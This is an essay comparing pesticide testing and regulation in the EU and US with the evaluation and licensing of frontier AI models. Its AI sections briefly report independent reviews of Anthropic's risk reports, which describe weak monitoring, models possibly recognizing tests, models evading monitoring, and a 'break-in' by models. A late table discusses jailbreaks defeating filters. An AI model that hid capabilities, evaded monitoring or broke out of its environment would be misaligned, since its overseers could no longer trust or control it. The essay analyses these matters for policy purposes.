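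The count of nine includes some doubtful cases. For three of the substances, the company that applied for renewal had not paid for the study, and Mie and Rudén could not tell whether the applicant knew about it. European officials had also already seen the ethoprophos study that the later dossier left out. They assessed it in 2005 and reported no effects on the pups' behaviour, although EPA's evaluators had found effects at every dose a few months earlier.

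Bayer and Syngenta replied that they had met the EU's data requirements, which did not routinely include this kind of study. That would explain not doing a study, but the companies were accused of not reporting studies they had done. Regulators responded case by case. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) asked for the buprofezin study and told the officials reviewing pyridaben about the study of that substance. It already had the fluazinam study when Mie and Rudén wrote to it.

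The glyphosate-trimesium study was harder to interpret. Young rats moved less after their mothers received 25 milligrams per kilogram a day, so EPA set the highest dose without observed harm (the NOAEL) at 10. Dividing that figure by the usual 100 would have given ordinary glyphosate a daily limit of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a fifth of the present European limit. The European Chemicals Agency confirmed the effect but set the study aside because it could not rule out impurities as the cause and because companies no longer sell this salt of glyphosate. Mie and Rudén believe that the agency mistook water in the sample for an impurity. Even if they are right, the trimesium part of the salt might have caused the effect, so the study is a reason to test ordinary glyphosate for the same harm but does not prove that it causes it.

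Nobody knows how common withholding is. The comparison could not detect a study that a company kept from both EPA and the EU, so the true share may be higher. But companies may be more careful to submit studies that appear on the standard list. The penalties are easier to judge. In 2012 the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline accepted a criminal fine of about $243 million for not giving American regulators certain safety data on a diabetes medicine. Mie and Rudén know of no case in which an EU country has punished a pesticide company for a similar failure, and a company that is caught only has to hand over the study.

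### Slanted design and interpretation

Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide that farmers used for decades on fruit, maize and other crops. In 1998 a laboratory working for its manufacturer, Dow, finished a study of its effects on young rats' brains and concluded that it did no particular harm to their development, even at high doses. In *Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides*, Mie, Rudén and Grandjean (2018) re-examined the raw data and found that one measurement of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, was smaller in treated pups at every dose. The summary sent to regulators did not mention this.

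They also criticised the design. The laboratory gave chlorpyrifos to the mothers, and very little of it seems to have reached the nursing pups while their brains were growing quickly. The laboratory gave another group lead nitrate to check that the tests could detect a substance known to harm the developing brain. The behavioural tests found no effects in that group either, so they may also have missed effects of chlorpyrifos.

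Juberg, Hoberman and colleagues (2019) defended the study's design, conduct and interpretation in a *Letter to the editor*. They worked for Dow, its agricultural successor Corteva and the testing company Charles River, and Hoberman had led the original study. They knew the experiment best but also had the most to lose if it was flawed.

European experts discussed the question in April 2019. According to EFSA's *Statement on the available outcomes of the human health assessment*, they also considered studies that had followed children exposed to chlorpyrifos and related insecticides before birth. Most of the experts thought that some of these studies added to the evidence of harm to the developing brain at lower doses than regulators had been guarding against. The EU ended chlorpyrifos's approval in 2020. The reanalysis was not the only reason, since the experts had evidence from children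 as well as rats, but it removed a study that had seemed to show no harm to the brain.

A company can also slant a result by its choice of animal. Earlier studies of the fungicide fenamidone had shown effects on brain weight in one strain of rat, so EPA asked Bayer to test brain development in the same strain. Bayer used a different strain, and EPA then asked it to repeat part of the work. Bayer may have had an innocent reason for the switch, but using a different strain made the known effect harder to confirm.

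Mie and Rudén's nine missing studies allow a small test of whether laboratories interpret their own data favourably. For six of the studies, Mie and Rudén could compare the laboratory's NOAEL with the one regulators derived from the same experiment. The regulators' figure was lower in four cases. In a fifth, the figures matched, but the regulators identified a more serious effect at the next dose. The regulators never took a more favourable view than the laboratory. Six studies is a small sample, and Mie and Rudén chose them because they were missing from EU dossiers, but the comparison is still useful because both assessments used data from the same rats.

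### The retracted glyphosate review

In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of glyphosate by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. The review concluded that glyphosate posed no health risk to people at normal levels of exposure, and regulators and scientists cited it for the next 25 years.

People who believed that Roundup had given them cancer later sued Monsanto, and their lawyers obtained the company's internal emails. In one from February 2015, which California Insider quotes, an employee suggested that Monsanto could save money on a new paper by writing it itself, and that outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way.

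The journal retracted the review at the end of 2025. U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns against the industry, quotes the editor's explanation in *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*: the review relied solely on unpublished Monsanto studies and ignored other long-term studies available at the time. The editor also could not tell which parts Monsanto's employees had written, and said Monsanto might have paid the three authors without the paper disclosing it, according to extracts published by the nutrition scholar Nestle (2026).

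Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says that the review's acknowledgements disclosed the help of Monsanto's scientists. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the journal should reverse its decision. But thanking a company's scientists for their support does not tell readers that they drafted any of the text, and the 2015 email suggests that they drafted much of it.

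The retraction changes the case for glyphosate less than the headlines implied. It concerned who wrote the review and what they left out, and the editor did not find that the underlying experiments were false. EPA receives the reports of those experiments directly from companies. In The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025), an EPA spokesman said that the agency had considered more than 6,000 studies and that its next assessment would not rely on the retracted paper. The review probably most misled readers who had no access to the original reports and took it for the judgement of three independent scientists. The journal took about eight years to act on Monsanto's emails, which became public in 2017.

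### Whether funding changes results

Two comparisons suggest that industry-funded studies find less harm than other studies do. In 2016 Lisa Bero and colleagues reviewed animal experiments on the weedkiller atrazine and found that industry-funded experiments were less likely to conclude that it was harmful. In 2019 Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist who has testified for people suing Monsanto, compared the studies that EPA and the World Health Organization's cancer agency had used to judge whether glyphosate damages genes. EPA relied mostly on studies commissioned by companies, and 1 percent of those found damage, compared with about 70 percent of the published studies that the cancer agency mostly relied on.

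The two groups of studies behind this wide gap used different methods. Companies mostly ran standard tests, many of them on bacteria, and used pure glyphosate. Academics more often tested whole weedkillers, including the other ingredients, and looked for earlier or subtler damage to DNA, some of which cells can repair. Journals also prefer to publish positive findings, so a university laboratory that found no damage may never have written up its results. A fair test would compare company and independent laboratories that ran the same experiment on the same substance, but few such pairs exist because few people will pay to repeat an expensive guideline study without a reason.

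The atrazine and glyphosate comparisons show that the source of a study predicts its result, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from bias. Some of the difference may come from the data requirements. If regulators ask companies to test the pure active substance in bacteria, an honest company will produce a long list of negative results.

### In defence of the system

Defenders of the present system point out that a guideline study gives a regulator more information than most academic papers do. It usually has several dose groups and a control group, follows a known protocol, and includes records for each animal. An academic experiment may use a few animals and one dose, and the regulator often gets only the published article. Mie and colleagues could reanalyze and challenge Dow's chlorpyrifos study because the laboratory had recorded its measurements in detail and regulators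 had kept them.

This is a better defence of standard protocols and detailed records than of letting the company choose the laboratory. Mie and Rudén propose that regulators commission the studies and charge the applicant for them. The laboratory would then have to please the regulator to get more work. The regulator would need to be much larger, since EPA's four inspectors could not keep up even with inspecting the laboratories that companies had hired. Regulators might also be slow to admit flaws in studies they had designed.

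### Notification in the EU since 2021

The EU has chosen a smaller reform. Since March 2021, a company and its laboratory must notify EFSA of a safety study before the study starts. An application is invalid if it relies on a study that nobody notified, or if it leaves out a notified study without good reason. The company can correct the application but must then wait an extra six months. EFSA also publishes the studies in each dossier, apart from confidential details, so outsiders can look for mistakes during the assessment.

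Notification should make it much harder for companies to withhold studies whose results they dislike, because it creates a record of each study before anyone knows how it will turn out. Publication helps with slanted interpretation, since more people can now check a company's data, as Mie and colleagues did for chlorpyrifos. Neither measure prevents a company from choosing an insensitive rat strain, although outsiders can now point out that choice sooner.

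The main weakness is that the duty does not cover studies that began before March 2021. Companies rarely repeat old studies when they renew an approval, and few substances are new. Mie and Rudén counted 318 approved substances, of which the EU had approved only four for the first time in the previous five years. European regulators will therefore depend mostly on older studies for many years. Inspectors already see lists of the studies that each laboratory has carried out, and Mie and Rudén suggest that they could use those lists to find older studies that companies did not submit. That would cost far less than repeating the studies.

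### AI developers' own risk reports

AI developers likewise design most of the safety tests for their own models, run them and interpret the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument on a series of claims, such as that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also lists ways the argument might fail, for example if models recognize tests more often than the company thinks. The report includes a review by Claude, the company's own model.

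METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the part of that report on misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

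That matters for licensing because a conclusion that a model is safe, if based on its limited capabilities, may not hold for the next model. A pesticide's toxicity does not change after approval, so a regulator can rely on a sound toxicity study for years. In Anthropic's case, the reassuring evidence was the most likely to go out of date.

METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described its review as fairly light. This resembles judging a pesticide from the company's summary of its studies. Investigators exposed Industrial Bio-Test by comparing its reports with its raw data, and METR had no equivalent data for this review. Even so, the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had removed from the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

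Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or remove parts of it, but did neither. METR (2026) criticised the company more sharply in May, concluding that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. An evaluator can evidently disagree in public with the company that chose it, but the public cannot know how a company would use a veto on a review that threatened its business.

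### Closer access, with redactions

In October Anthropic changed the terms, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. Anthropic can still remove confidential information.

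The first results showed how much that exception can cover. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers advance faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the removal and to list, in general terms, what was missing. Readers therefore know roughly what they haven't seen, whereas European pesticide regulators had no warning that nine studies were missing.

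The closer access also led to a sharper disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Such a threshold is of little use if only the company decides when a model has crossed it.

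A company can find problems while preparing records for an outsider, before the outsider has read them. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found the fourth break-in by its models, which its first search had missed.

Critics doubt that METR is independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside from an audit, and adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time.

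The last objection seems to me the most serious, because it would apply even to an evaluator with no friends in the industry. METR has long said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it needs their permission to do them. An evaluator that needs a company's goodwill to keep working has a reason to avoid offending it, even if the company pays it nothing. Social ties are harder to avoid while so few people know how to test frontier models and most of them have worked in or near the companies.

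Anthropic says that an evaluator should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. It has also engaged Accenture, a consulting firm that sells services built on Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation. A rule that bars only financial dependence would not exclude evaluators with this kind of interest.

### Who chooses the auditor

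Six companies are due to hire outside auditors by December 31 under the White House accord. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that each company hires its own auditor and faces no consequences for missing the date. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies' boards are due to hold reviews in January. The control standards are also due that month, so the auditors will start work before anyone has settled what they should check. Pesticide testing also began before its standards were set, so laboratories produced safety data for a decade or more without rules for keeping records.

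The bills in Congress divide the work differently:

| Proposal | Who would evaluate | Who would choose the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Outside auditor | The company |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Outside evaluator, with no licence needed | The company |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Verification organisation with a government licence | The company, from those with a licence |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisation | Depends on the rules for assigning one |
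| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the company | The government |

Under FRONTIER, a large developer would hire its verification organisation and presumably pay it, much as a pesticide company hires a laboratory. A verification organisation that did careless work could lose its licence, a penalty that pesticide laboratories did not face before good laboratory practice. Developers could still look for the most lenient organisation on the list. Anthropic's draft, which Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* as a variation on FRONTIER, would drop the licence and therefore this safeguard.

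SAFE would remove the developer's choice. Its weak point is staffing, which can suffer when a budget shrinks, as it did with EPA's laboratory inspectors. Congress could reduce that risk by charging developers a fee, as EPA does when it reviews a pesticide application. FRONTIER and MONITOR could also take a middle course, close to what Mie and Rudén propose for pesticides, in which the developer pays and the regulator assigns an organisation from the licensed list. Evaluators would then have less reason to worry about losing a client, and developers could not shop around for an evaluator.

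None of these arrangements alone deals with selective reporting. A developer can run an evaluation many times in a day, with different prompts and settings, and report the runs that look best. The EU's notification rule would be hard to apply to every such test, because an AI test may take minutes to set up, while a rat study takes months. A regulator could still require developers to register in advance the tests they will base a release decision on, and to keep transcripts of every run. An evaluator could then check the reported result against all the transcripts.

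## Regulating by hazard and regulating by risk

Hazard is a product's capacity to cause harm, whatever the exposure. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, given how people use the product and who comes into contact with it. A regulator who goes by hazard refuses a chemical because of the harm it can do. One who goes by risk also considers how much of it will reach people and wildlife, and may approve a very dangerous chemical if that amount is close to zero.

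The two approaches can rank the same products in opposite order. Suppose one company sells a rat poison in locked bait boxes and another sells a mild weedkiller that farmers spray over wide areas (the numbers are invented):

| | Rat poison | Weedkiller |
|---|---|---|
| NOAEL in animals (mg/kg a day) | 1 | 100 |
| Acceptable dose for people, after dividing by 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Dose people actually receive | 0.0001 | 2 |
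| Actual dose as a share of the acceptable dose | 1 percent | 200 percent |

The poison is the greater hazard because it is 100 times more toxic, but the weedkiller is the greater risk because people receive twice the acceptable dose of it. The risk ranking depends on the third row, which the regulator usually knows least about. If a child broke open a bait box and swallowed 0.03 milligrams of the poison per kilogram of body weight, the dose would be three times the limit.

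Hazard-based laws mostly sort chemicals by the kind of harm they do and the strength of the evidence for it. The EU puts known human carcinogens in category 1A, presumed ones, usually based on animal evidence, in 1B, and suspected ones in 2. These categories don't measure potency, so a thoroughly studied weak carcinogen can rank above a less studied strong one.

### The European cut-offs

Before the present EU law, a pesticide could win approval even if it caused cancer, according to PAN Europe's *Cut-off criteria*, a page from a group that campaigns against pesticides. The cut-off criteria changed this. They are in Annex II of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), and as adopted they bar substances with any of these properties:

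| Property | What counts | Exception for negligible exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Causes mutations | Category 1A or 1B | No |
| Causes cancer | Category 1A or 1B | Yes |
| Harms reproduction | Category 1A or 1B | Yes |
| Disrupts hormones | May harm people or wildlife as a result | Yes |
| Persistent organic pollutant | Lasts for months, builds up in living things and travels far | No |
| Persistent, accumulating and toxic | For example, a half-life in soil above 120 days and a concentration in water animals more than 2,000 times that in the water, plus toxicity | No |
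| Very persistent and very accumulating | For example, a half-life in soil above 180 days and a concentration in water animals more than 5,000 times that in the water | No |

The last rule requires no evidence of toxicity. If a chemical has a half-life of 180 days, about a quarter of it is still in the soil a year later, and nobody can remove it if scientists then discover that it is harmful.

Human exposure counts as negligible if farmers use the product in a closed system, or in another way that rules out human contact, and if residues in food stay below a very low default limit. EU law also allows approval for up to five years if a substance is the only way to control a serious danger to plant health. This second exception does not cover mutagens, persistent substances, known carcinogens, or presumed carcinogens that have no safe threshold. A substance that clears every cut-off must still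 pass an ordinary risk assessment.

In 2016 the Commission tried to loosen the rule for hormone disruptors by changing "negligible exposure" to "negligible risk". PAN Europe opposed the change. A hormone disruptor that drifts from an open field and gives the neighbours a thousandth of the harmful dose might pass a test of negligible risk, but it would fail a test of negligible exposure because the neighbours come into contact with it. The criteria the EU adopted in 2018 kept the word "exposure".

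### The American calculation

FIFRA has no comparable list of forbidden properties. If EPA decides that a pesticide probably causes cancer, it goes on to estimate how many cancers. For a carcinogen with no known safe dose, the basic sum is:

added lifetime risk = daily dose × cancer potency

Suppose a pesticide adds 1 percentage point to a person's chance of cancer for each milligram per kilogram of body weight taken in daily over a lifetime. Someone who eats 0.0001 milligrams per kilogram a day in food has an added risk of one in a million, which is about the most EPA allows for residues. A farmworker who absorbs 0.005 milligrams per kilogram a day has an added risk of 5 in 100,000. EPA can weigh the farmworker's risk against the value of the crop, or reduce that risk by requiring gloves or a closed tractor cab.

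The two systems reached different decisions on the fungicide chlorothalonil. The EU ended its approval in 2019, after EFSA proposed putting it in carcinogen category 1B and raised concerns about groundwater. EPA also considers chlorothalonil a likely human carcinogen but has kept it registered. In EPA's view, the tumours in animals follow kidney damage, so a dose too low to cause that damage should not cause cancer.

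### The argument for cut-offs

Supporters of cut-offs appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators may act against a serious possible harm before the science is settled. PAN Europe's *Strengthening EU Guidance on negligible exposure to pesticides* (2025) describes the regulation as rooted in this principle. The supporters' argument has three premises: regulators cannot reliably predict or control exposure, some effects have no known safe dose, and farmers have alternatives.

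Good evidence supports the premise about exposure. Insecticides in European waters often exceeded the levels regulators had predicted would be acceptable, and dicamba's label allows spraying only in conditions that a farmer may rarely get. Regulators may also lack measurements of exposure. Chartres, Sass and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conducting evaluations of evidence* that monitoring of glyphosate in food and waterways was limited in 2015, although the world was using roughly 1.8 billion pounds of it a year.

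Critics of cut-offs answer that exposure is much easier to control in some uses, such as a locked bait box, than in others, such as a sprayed field. They can add that EU law itself relies on predicting exposure whenever regulators grant the exception for negligible exposure. Defenders can reply that checking whether a system is closed is far easier than estimating a dose. This reply works only if "negligible" means close to zero. According to PAN Europe, draft guidance would have set the limit as high as about a tenth of the level considered safe, so regulators would still have had to estimate doses.

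The premise about safe doses is strongest for chemicals that damage DNA directly. In principle a single molecule can cause the mutation that starts a tumour, so halving the dose halves the risk but never removes it. Still, a risk can be too small to matter without being zero. Many carcinogens also seem to have a threshold because they cause tumours only after injuring tissue, as EPA believes of chlorothalonil. But a threshold is hard to prove for people because, unlike laboratory rats, they vary widely in health and age and may already be exposed to other chemicals with the same effect. The premise therefore supports a ban on mutagens better than a ban on every carcinogen, and the EU's exceptions partly reflect this distinction.

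The premise about alternatives is the weakest. When EPA banned most uses of DDT in 1972, many cotton growers turned to methyl parathion, which breaks down quickly but can kill a farmworker who gets it on the skin. EPA delayed the ban by six months, partly so that farmers could learn to handle the substitutes. A cut-off for persistence would reject DDT and let methyl parathion proceed to ordinary risk assessment. A ban can also end low-risk uses along with dangerous ones, and pests develop resistance faster when farmers have fewer chemicals to rotate.

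EU law addresses these problems for "candidates for substitution", substances that come close to a cut-off or worry regulators for other reasons. Cook and colleagues list the duty to consider replacing pesticides as one way EU law is stricter than American law. But a regulator can refuse a product on this ground only if the alternative carries a significantly lower risk, works about as well without significant practical or economic disadvantages, and leaves enough variety among pesticides to limit resistance. The cut-offs include no such comparison. Their defenders can say that companies have little reason to develop an alternative while the old product still sells, and that the five-year exception covers real emergencies. That is a fair answer on lost uses, but it doesn't deal with worse substitutes, which a regulator can avoid only by looking at what farmers are likely to use next.

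### Glyphosate and cancer

Under a cut-off, approval depends heavily on how experts classify a chemical, and they can disagree. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". It found limited evidence of cancer in people, sufficient evidence in animals and strong evidence that glyphosate can damage DNA. That November EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) decided in 2017 and again in 2022 that the evidence did not justify classifying it as a carcinogen. EPA called it "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" in 2017.

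*Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, by staff of EFSA and Germany's risk assessment institute, treats IARC's "probably carcinogenic" rating as equivalent to the EU's category 1B. If ECHA had agreed with IARC, the cut-off would have barred farmers from spraying glyphosate on open fields.

#### Different questions

The common explanation that IARC looks at hazard and regulators look at risk accounts for very little of the dispute, because EFSA and ECHA were also classifying a hazard when they disagreed with IARC. It fits a joint United Nations meeting on pesticide residues better, because that meeting's 2016 conclusion and IARC's could both be true. The meeting could not exclude the possibility that glyphosate causes cancer in mice at very high doses, but it judged a cancer risk to people from their diet unlikely.

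The agencies also classified different things. IARC considered glyphosate together with the weedkillers that contain it, while the EU assessed glyphosate alone. This matters for the evidence on DNA, because the EU's experts accepted that some whole products, or one of their added ingredients, might damage DNA. It matters much less for the animal evidence, because both sides relied on studies of pure glyphosate. Chartres and colleagues argue that neither difference was a main reason for the split. One of them, Christopher Portier, advised IARC's glyphosate panel and later worked for lawyers suing Monsanto, but the EU scientists were also defending their own assessment.

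#### Different studies

IARC used only publicly available evidence. For the company studies, it relied on summaries that regulators had published years before. EFSA had the full reports, including five valid studies, two in mice and three in rats, that IARC did not consider. It would be natural to suppose that the extra studies cleared glyphosate. In rats they did add more negative results. In mice they added more signs of cancer, as the results in male mice show:

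| Tumour | Study | Mice with tumours, from no glyphosate to the highest dose | Highest dose (mg/kg a day) | Considered by IARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | 1983 | 1, 0, 1, 3 | 4,841 | Yes |
| Kidney | 1997 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 4,348 | No |
| Lymphoma | 1997 | 2, 2, 0, 6 | 4,348 | No |
| Lymphoma | 2009 | 0, 1, 2, 5 | 810 | No |
| Blood vessels | 1993 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Blood vessels | 1997 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 4,348 | No |

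Each group had about 50 mice. In all six rows, tumours became significantly more common as the dose rose, and four of the six come from studies that IARC did not use. Access to more studies therefore cannot be the main reason the EU was less worried.

#### Different weighing

Most of the gap comes from how IARC and EFSA weighed results like these. In the 1993 study, all four mice with blood-vessel tumours had received the highest dose. If glyphosate had no effect and the four tumours fell at random among the 200 mice, all four would land in that group about once in 280 times. A trend test, which uses every group, relies on this reasoning. A pairwise test compares the highest-dose group only with the untreated mice, and if the four tumours fell at random between those two groups, all four would land in the highest-dose group about once in 17 times. IARC gave weight to the trend, while EFSA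 gave weight to the lack of a significant pairwise result and noted that the laboratory had seen similar numbers of these tumours in untreated mice before.

Chartres and colleagues object that EPA's own cancer guidelines treat a significant result in either test as enough to rule out chance. Requiring both makes it easier to miss a real carcinogen. They also cite IARC's view that untreated mice in the same experiment are usually a better comparison than those from past experiments.

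The EU scientists have two stronger replies. First, four of the six trends depend on doses above 4,000 milligrams per kilogram, more than four times the recommended maximum, at which the mice were visibly unwell. When injured tissue regrows, it can produce tumours that a lower dose would never cause. Second, the results are inconsistent between studies. Five of 51 mice had lymphoma at 810 milligrams in the 2009 study, but none of 50 had it at 838 in the 1997 study. Chartres and colleagues answer that laboratories use different diets, strains and study lengths, and that a later pooled analysis that adjusted for such differences found consistent effects for many tumours.

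Neither verdict fits the mouse data well. There are too many trends to dismiss easily, but most appear only at extreme doses, and researchers who test many tumour types in two sexes will find some trends by chance. Category 2, for suspected carcinogens, would have been defensible, and it would not have triggered the cut-off for cancer.

The two systems do not always diverge in this direction. Of 53 pesticides that both IARC and the EU had classified by 2017, about half had equivalent classifications. The EU was stricter on 14 of the others and IARC on 11.

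#### Farmers and lymphoma

The evidence on glyphosate in people mainly concerns non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Several case-control studies, which ask patients and people without the disease about past exposure, found a link. But patients looking for a cause may remember their spraying differently from the comparison group. Cohort studies avoid this problem by recording exposure first and then tracking who falls ill.

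The largest single cohort is the Agricultural Health Study, which enrolled pesticide applicators in Iowa and North Carolina from 1993 to 1997. In 2018 Gabriella Andreotti and colleagues reported on 54,251 of them, of whom 83 percent had used glyphosate. The heaviest users had 0.87 times the lymphoma rate of non-users, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.20. A large increase is therefore unlikely, though a modest one remains possible. The heaviest users had 2.44 times the rate of one form of leukaemia, but the interval, from 0.94 to 6.32, is consistent with no effect. The study's main weakness is that over a third of the applicators did not answer the follow-up questionnaire, so the researchers had to estimate their later exposure.

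In 2019 Luoping Zhang and colleagues combined the Agricultural Health Study with five case-control studies, looking only at the most exposed people in each. They found a 41 percent higher risk of lymphoma, with a confidence interval of 13 to 75 percent. Roughly 2 in 100 Americans develop this cancer, so that increase would mean nearly 3 in 100 among heavy users. The result depends partly on their decision to use the Agricultural Health Study's relative risk for exposure at least 20 years earlier, which was 1.12, instead of its main figure of 0.87. Three of the researchers had sat on the panel that advised EPA on glyphosate in 2016. EPA reviewed the analysis and kept its conclusion in January 2020.

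In another 2019 analysis, Maria Leon and colleagues pooled the American cohort with French and Norwegian ones, covering more than 300,000 farmers and farmworkers. They found no overall link between glyphosate and lymphoma, but a 36 percent higher risk of the most common subtype, with a confidence interval whose low end was no increase. IARC's description of the human evidence as "limited" still seems right. These estimates apply to people who spray glyphosate, not to those who eat traces of it.

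#### The 2025 rat study

The Ramazzini Institute, an independent cancer research centre in Italy, published a rat study in June 2025. Its researchers gave the rats glyphosate or one of two commercial weedkillers in drinking water, starting before birth and continuing for two years. The doses were 0.5, 5 and 50 milligrams per kilogram a day, with 51 males and 51 females in each group. The lowest dose equals the EU's acceptable daily intake, and the highest is far below the doses in the mouse studies.

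The researchers reported more tumours at over a dozen sites, including the blood, skin, liver and thyroid. About half of the leukaemia deaths among treated rats came in the first year of life, while none of more than 1,600 untreated rats in the institute's earlier studies had developed leukaemia that young. If these findings are correct, the EU's limit is not safe.

The results call for caution. Many of the tumour types appeared in only a few animals, and with nine treated groups, two sexes and so many sites, some differences would arise by chance. Earlier long-term studies gave rats up to 20 times the new study's highest dose without finding a similar pattern, although most of them did not expose the rats before birth. EFSA also set aside leukaemia and lymphoma findings from the institute's earlier study of the sweetener aspartame, partly because those rats had chronic lung disease. The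 European Commission asked EFSA and ECHA to assess the new study. In the United States, EPA released its own search of the glyphosate literature for public comment in August 2026 (Aidala, 2026, *EPA Releases Glyphosate Human Health Open Literature Search Document for Public Comment*).

### Compute and capability as triggers

AI laws also have to specify which models they cover, and several do so by the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the FRONTIER Act would use the same threshold. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A compute trigger resembles a hazard rule because it ignores how people will use the model. It is a crude one because computation does no harm in itself and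 is only a proxy for capability, much as the size of a chemical factory might be a proxy for the toxicity of what it makes.

Compute is an attractive measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. But a compute threshold can go out of date. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in one year would need only about 10²⁵ two years later.

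Something like this has already happened. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* adds that these included models that set new performance records. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic later clarified that the figure also covers the later stages of training. That matters because California's law counts those stages.

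Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are exceptions that did exceed 10²⁶. If so, the trigger would still cover the models that alarmed the government in June, and Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer. But a duty that applies to each model above the threshold, such as publishing a transparency report, would not apply to most of what Anthropic released this year. The 10²⁶ threshold can still identify the very largest training runs, but it has failed as a test of whether a model is near the frontier.

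Lowering the number would cover more models, including harmless ones, without solving the underlying problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers limit themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not pass each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. But much of a model's ability now comes from later training by trial and error, called reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability.

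Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring safety problems of its own. As with DDT, a rule against one hazardous property can steer people to a substitute that may be worse. Anthropic would prefer to combine several measures, including what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors.

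A capability trigger is closer to a toxicity test, since it depends on what the model can do, but it has its own measurement problem. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computation. A model could therefore fall below a legal threshold simply because the tester stopped early. A law would have to set how much computation testers use, and raise that amount as computation became cheaper for people who might misuse the model.

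The two triggers could work in sequence, as cheap and expensive tests do for pesticides. Models above a fairly low compute threshold would have to be tested, and whether they needed a licence would depend on the capability results. Officials would also need the power to regulate a model below the threshold if it turned out to be dangerous.

### Counting safeguards

A risk assessment for AI also covers who can use the model, what its filters block and whether anyone monitors its use. California leaves much of this assessment to companies, which have most of the expertise, and lets government bodies check their claims, as GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes.

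Safeguards can reverse the ranking of two models, just as the bait box did for the rat poison. Suppose that 1,000 people a year seriously try to use each model for an attack (again, the numbers are invented):

| | Stronger model, offered as a filtered service | Weaker model, free to download |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that get past the safeguards | 1 percent | 100 percent |
| Chance that the model's help makes such an attempt succeed | 5 percent | 1 percent |
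| Expected successful attacks a year | 0.5 | 10 |

A capability trigger would apply to the stronger model first, although the weaker one does 20 times the damage. It would also give developers little credit for building good filters. But the 1 percent is the least reliable number in the table. If somebody published a jailbreak that always worked, the stronger model's expected toll would rise immediately from 0.5 to 50. Exposure to a pesticide seldom changes that fast. The argument that regulators cannot reliably predict or control exposure is therefore stronger for AI than for most chemicals.

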